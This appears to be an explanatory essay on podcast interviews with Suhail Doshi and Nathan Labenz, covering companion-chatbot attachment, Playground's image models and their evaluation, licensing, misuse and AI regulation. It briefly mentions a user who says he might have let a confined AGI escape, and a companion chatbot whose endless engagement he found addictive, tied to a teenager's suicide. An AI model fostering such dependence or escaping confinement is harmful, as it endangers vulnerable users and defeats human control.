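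One sceptical reader argued that Blaked had contributed to the illusion by changing the subject whenever Charlotte said something slightly nonsensical, and another called it wilful self-deception. Both may be right, but that would hardly make the attachment less of a problem, since users of companion chatbots often experience them as emotionally real while knowing that they are artificial.

People can become attached to an AI without being as lonely as Blaked seems to have been. *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (Hill, 2025) describes a 28-year-old woman with a busy social life who spent hours at a time talking to an AI boyfriend. This single case doesn't show how common such attachments are.

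Labenz returned to Blaked's post after the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had talked extensively with a Character.AI character. He said he didn't know enough to judge the company's role, which was the subject of a lawsuit. But he argued that chatbots need better systems for recognising users in crisis, and that some developers had acquired more power than they had taken responsibility for. He still wanted AI toys for his own children because he thought the toys could be fun and teach well.

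Doshi was similarly divided when the hosts asked what life would be like in 2050 for his son, then 18 months old. He and his wife had wondered what their son might do that would make them uncomfortable, and Doshi's answer was marrying an AI. He also pictured the boy staying indoors with an AI friend that was always interested in him and never got tired. Blaked had found the same quality addictive in Charlotte, who never needed a break, so nothing ended their conversations.

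But Doshi compared himself to his own parents, who had watched him spend his childhood on the internet and probably assumed he was getting into trouble, which he said he was. One of the hosts joked that Doshi's son would tell him he didn't get it. Doshi imagined protesting that the friend wasn't real, and his son citing some future test more advanced than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

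He thought the first AI religion might not be far off either. Its followers could talk to their god and get answers. He found this strange, but said it could be "a really positive thing for humanity" if the religion had good values and principles. Outsiders would keep telling believers that their god wasn't real, and believers would find that offensive.

### Catastrophic risk and regulation

The 2023 interview does not discuss human extinction, people losing control of AI, government regulation, or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The closest it comes to regulation is Doshi's passing remark about copyright issues with public data. The hosts' introduction mentions that OpenAI released DALL-E 2 cautiously and at first blocked realistic faces.

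Blaked's story was an obvious opening to discuss the risks of AI. He wrote that he considered artificial general intelligence the greatest existential risk to humanity, and that he might have been unable to resist letting a real one out of confinement. But the host told it only as a story about a man's feelings, and Doshi responded that things would be crazy next year.

Nobody asked Doshi about any of these risks, so his silence is not evidence of agreement or opposition. Labenz did not mention them either, despite his long-standing interest in the dangers of AI.

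## January 2024: image models, rules for generative AI and the host's view of risk

Doshi returned to The Cognitive Revolution in January 2024, seven weeks after Playground published the first model it had trained itself. According to the podcast's chapter list, most of the first hour was about how good image models were and what limited them. Doshi and the host spent nearly eight minutes on reconstructing pictures from a person's thoughts, six on rules for generative AI, three on sharing revenue with artists, and a little over four on minimum standards for application developers (companies that build products on AI models).

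The list gives only the subjects. The nearest published transcript of Doshi's own words is from an interview he gave Latent Space in December 2023, two days after the model came out.

In the January 2024 interview, Doshi complained that graphics was in a "GPT-2 moment", and said that even GPT-3 had been exciting but had no significant business use. As he described it, people typed something into a box and got a cool picture with slightly wrong hands, which they might put on a blog post. In February 2023 he had hoped Playground would have "a GPT-2 for pixels" by the end of the year, and by his own description the field had got about that far.

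### Playground v2

Playground had been offering its users Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the larger successor to Stable Diffusion that came out in July 2023. Users liked it, but Doshi thought it hadn't gone nearly far enough, and he saw little progress in open models after it. He could wait for somebody else to improve on it or try to do so himself.

Playground v2 came out on 5 December 2023. The company trained it from scratch rather than starting from Stable Diffusion's weights, but copied SDXL's architecture. Hobbyists had built many tools for SDXL, and Doshi wanted those tools to work on the new model with little more than retraining.

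Playground published the finished weights along with those from two earlier stages of training, at 256 and 512 pixels. Developers usually release only the final version, which they have already adjusted to make attractive pictures. Doshi said the early weights were for academics, who often had between one and eight graphics processors, far fewer than a company would use. He hoped they would work on keeping a face the same from one picture to the next and on editing, where he still counted *InstructPix2Pix* as one of only two interesting papers.

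Latent Space called the model "fully open source". The licence, *Playground v2 Community License*, doesn't support that description. Playground (2023) let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for nothing, including commercially, but with conditions:

- A company whose core business was generating or editing images needed a separate licence once its products passed a million monthly users, and Playground could refuse.
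- Nobody could use the model, or pictures it made, to improve any other text-to-image model, apart from versions of v2 itself.
- Anyone who sued Playground, claiming that the model or its pictures infringed their intellectual property, lost the licence.
- An appendix banned a list of uses, including exploiting minors, harassment, and spreading verifiably false information in order to harm people.

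Playground had hundreds of thousands of users at the time, so a startup of its size could probably have built on v2 for free, just as Playground had built on Stable Diffusion. The first two conditions were aimed at larger companies and rival model builders. They are a sensible compromise for a company that wants outside researchers to improve its model but doesn't want to help its competitors.

### Measuring a pretty picture

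Playground's main evidence for v2 was a comparison with SDXL. The company showed thousands of its users pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, one by each model, and asked which they preferred. It reported that users favoured v2 over SDXL by 2.5 to 1 across more than 2,600 prompts. One of the hosts had suggested this kind of comparison in the 2023 interview.

The next version, Playground v2.5, did better still. Li, Kamko and colleagues, including Doshi, reported in *Playground v2.5* (2024) that users favoured the model 4.8 times as often as SDXL. At least seven people judged each pair of images without knowing which model had made which, and a model won the pair only if it led by at least two votes.

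That rule reduces the influence of odd individual tastes, but it also makes the ratio overstate the preference for v2.5. Suppose exactly seven people vote on each pair. A split of four to three is a tie, so a model needs five votes to win. If every voter independently had a 61% chance of preferring v2.5, it would win about 43% of pairs and lose about 9%, a ratio of roughly 4.8 to 1. If voters always agreed with one another, the same ratio would mean that they preferred v2.5 83% of the time. The true figure is probably between 61% and 83%, assuming that the ratio leaves out ties.

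The voters were also Playground's users. Li and colleagues called this the harshest test, because the model had to please these people. The vote is a good test of whether Playground was improving its product. It is a weaker test of whether people who don't use Playground would agree, because the company had used its users' ratings to choose some of the training pictures.

Doshi also acknowledged that the thousand prompts Playground wrote for the v2 study included some that every model failed, such as a horse riding an astronaut. When both pictures are wrong, he said, people just pick the prettier one.

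Playground also released a benchmark, MJHQ-30K, that needs no voters. It consists of 30,000 pictures made with Midjourney 5.2, a rival's image generator, in ten categories of 3,000 each. Software filtered them for attractiveness and for how well they matched their prompts. A model's score is its Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from this collection. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a long list of numbers, and the software works out the average μ of those lists and their covariance Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. For two collections of pictures,

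FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower score means that the two collections are more alike. The scores in Playground's description of v2.5 fall in the same order as the votes:

| Model | FID on MJHQ-30K | Users' preference over SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 9.55 | – |
| Playground v2 | 7.07 | 2.5 times |
| Playground v2.5 | 4.48 | 4.8 times |

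Three models are too few to prove much. When Swyx pointed out that FID doesn't measure whether a smile looks right, Doshi agreed that it was "generally a bad metric", useful up to a point and then irrelevant.

Doshi explained the choice of Midjourney by saying that researchers like to compare themselves with something they know they can beat, whereas everyone had to admit that Midjourney was the best. But a benchmark that rewards resemblance to Midjourney cannot show that a model is better than Midjourney, and Doshi said he would replace it if Playground ever surpassed Midjourney. By February 2024 Li and colleagues were reporting that users preferred Playground v2.5 to Midjourney 5.2, but in the same paper they still counted a closer resemblance to Midjourney's pictures as an improvement.

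### v2.5, v3 and the sale of the company

Playground also published the weights of v2.5. According to the text in its *Clarify permission to fine tune*, the licence kept the million-user threshold and the ban on improving other image models. Li and colleagues reported that people had downloaded v2 more than 135,000 times in the previous month.

The most visible improvement was in colour. In Stable Diffusion, even the noisiest training examples kept a faint trace of the original picture, including its overall brightness. The network learned to rely on that trace, but it generated pictures from pure noise, which is neither bright nor dark, so they tended towards medium brightness. SDXL could not make a completely black image. Playground fixed the problem by retraining its model with a noise schedule that ends with almost none of the picture left.

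Faces improved because Playground used people's ratings to select a small set of very good pictures for a final round of training. This was a modest version of the loop Doshi had described in February 2023, in which users supply the data that improves the product. In that interview, he also predicted that people would stop typing Greg Rutkowski's name into prompts, but a year later several of the sample pictures in his own company's paper came from prompts that ended with it.

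Playground v3, from September 2024, was a much larger departure. *Playground v3* (Liu, Akhgari and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 24 billion parameters, compared with the three billion that Playground lists for v2. Doshi was again a co-author.

Earlier image models processed the prompt with a fairly small text model and used only its final output. Playground v3 used Llama 3, a language model whose weights Meta publishes. Each of Llama 3's 32 layers sends its output directly to a matching layer in the image model. Playground left Llama 3 unchanged. Llama 3 needs to run only once per picture because the prompt stays the same throughout.

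One chapter of the January interview covered how images are rich in information but lack the right annotation, and v3 describes Playground's response. A typical caption might say "man on a beach" and leave out the light, the rocks and the checked shirt. A model trained on such captions has little chance to learn which words describe those details. Playground therefore built its own captioning model and used it to write six captions for every training picture, from a few general words to a dense paragraph. Each time a picture came up in training, the software chose one of the six at random. Liu and colleagues found that the model gave varied results for short prompts and followed long ones more closely.

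To test the captioner, they wrote and published CapsBench, a set of 2,471 yes-or-no questions about 200 pictures. A language model answered the questions from the captions alone, so it could not correctly answer a question about something the caption left out.

They also relaxed the compression that had limited fine detail. Stable Diffusion's encoder keeps four numbers for each small patch of the picture, while v3's keeps 16. If the patches are still 8 by 8 pixels, the compressed picture is 12 times smaller than the original, rather than 48 times. That helps with small faces and lettering. v3 could write legible text, which v2 had not been designed to do.

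Liu and colleagues claimed that v3 had "super-human graphic design ability" for stickers, posters and logos, because people often preferred its designs to those of human designers. The result is impressive for a single picture, but the comparison did not test other parts of a designer's job, such as finding out what the client wants and revising the work.

Playground doesn't appear to have published v3's weights. Doshi had already told Latent Space that the company would train a better model than the one it had just given away. The Gradient's podcast interview *Suhail Doshi* (May 2024) has a six-minute chapter called "When to stop open-sourcing?", but its public outline doesn't give his answer. If v3 did stay private, Playground kept its own model closed while depending on Meta's open one. Many companies do this, and it fits Doshi's view that the newest model is the one worth paying for.

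When Playground announced its $40 million in funding, it gave itself ten years to build an intelligence that would surpass humans at manipulating images (Playground's funding announcement). The company changed hands about two years later. On 5 December 2025, exactly two years after the release of v2, a new team announced that it had taken over following an acquisition completed about a month earlier. The new team thanked "Suhail" among the previous team and promised to keep the product going, but did not name the buyer (Playground, 2025, *Playground's Next Chapter*).

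### Doshi on misuse

Doshi discussed the dangers of image models at some length in the December 2023 interview. Swyx had asked about sexual images and copyrighted material, but Doshi addressed only sexual images.

He began with the 2024 American election year, saying he thought fake pictures, audio and video would be among its biggest risks because most people had no idea what the technology could do. He imagined trying to explain to an uncle or aunt that a video of President Biden was not real.

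Doshi said Playground filtered sexual images out of its training data so that the safety filters on its site had less to catch. Swyx mentioned the argument that such images teach a model anatomy. Doshi did not object in principle to a model learning what bodies look like, and cared more about how people used the model afterwards. He worried about a model that could both generate nudes and reproduce a particular person's face.

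This worry is awkward for him because consistent faces were the first thing he named when Swyx asked what research he wanted to see. Editing a holiday card photo so that a son is smiling requires the same ability as making a fake nude of a classmate. Doshi didn't suggest holding the research back.

Doshi said Playground saw terrible things on its site every day and had just finished a period of intensive safety work. He found it hard to decide which images to allow, since museums are full of nudes, people disagree about what is tasteful, and whole school classes were using the product.

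A company can enforce a boundary on its own site by blocking a prompt or closing an account. Once Playground published a model's weights, it could forbid harassment in the licence, but it could not see what people did with the file or take it back. Filtering the training data gives some protection that remains in the published weights, although further training can undo it. Doshi did not discuss this in December, two days after he had released a model's weights.

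He also did not say what the law should require. The Gradient interview ended with four minutes on "AGI discourse", the debate about artificial general intelligence, but the outline again gives only the subject. Chapter titles don't show whether he is worried or relaxed about AI catastrophe, or whether he is for or against regulation.

### Paying artists as streaming pays musicians

The January interview included a comparison between revenue sharing for artists and music streaming. Streaming services can pay musicians because they count plays and divide part of their income according to the count. An image generator has nothing as easy to count, because every training picture slightly adjusts the same weights, and a finished image has no record of which pictures influenced it.

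Equal shares would be simple but nearly worthless. If a company set aside $10 million for the makers of a billion training pictures, they would get one cent per picture.

Paying artists whenever a user types their name is closer to streaming. But at one cent per use, even Rutkowski, whose name people had used about 400,000 times, would have earned only $4,000, and artists whose names nobody typed would have earned nothing. Open weights make the problem worse because people can run the model at home, where no company counts the prompts or collects money.

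Music has moved faster, helped by organisations that already collect royalties. In September 2025 STIM, which collects them for Swedish songwriters, introduced a licence that charges AI music companies a share of their revenue. Authors have mostly had to sue. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over pirated copies. That lump sum covers past conduct and does not grow with the company's sales.

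### Labenz on risk and regulation

Labenz has said far more than Doshi about where AI might lead. He tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and has often discussed the larger dangers of AI on The Cognitive Revolution. Nearly half an hour of one question-and-answer episode, *AI AMA*, covered arguments about doom, existential risk, AI takeover and work on safety. He is also enthusiastic about AI and impatient with people who underrate current systems. He republished a conversation from another podcast on his own show as *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*.

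In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Discourse Deranged*, he called it "basically insane" to read a result as proof that language models cannot generalise, meaning that they cannot handle anything unlike their training data. He argued more broadly that people who are wrong about what AI can do will also argue badly about how to respond to it. Someone who thinks the models are a trick will see no need for rules, while someone who exaggerates their abilities may demand the wrong ones.

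Labenz's clearest statement on regulation concerns a set of voluntary commitments on responsible AI that 35 venture capital firms had signed. Others in the industry were furious. Some swore never to sign and told founders not to do business with the firms that had. Labenz told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast, that he found this baffling, because people who fear heavy-handed or misguided regulation ought to welcome something they can show the government as evidence that the industry has things under control.

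That is a good argument only if the commitments change what companies do, since otherwise they give a government little reason to hold back. Critics feared the opposite, that modest promises would lead to tougher demands. Torenberg raised the concern in *AI Discourse Deranged* that "this is a Trojan horse", presumably for binding rules.

The same episode also covered product liability, under which a company pays for harm its product causes. This would suit someone who distrusts regulators, because no official has to approve a model in advance. It works best when the harm is limited and a court can trace it to a product. It is much less useful against the catastrophes Labenz worries about, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and courts act only after the damage has occurred.

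In the published transcripts, Doshi and Labenz agree mainly that the company running a product should do something about harm to its users and others. Doshi described filtering data and policing a site, and said the hard part was deciding where to draw the line. Labenz, talking about companion chatbots after a teenager's suicide, thought some developers had taken on less responsibility than their power called for. Doshi was describing his own company's efforts, while Labenz was judging other people's and was readier to say they fell short.
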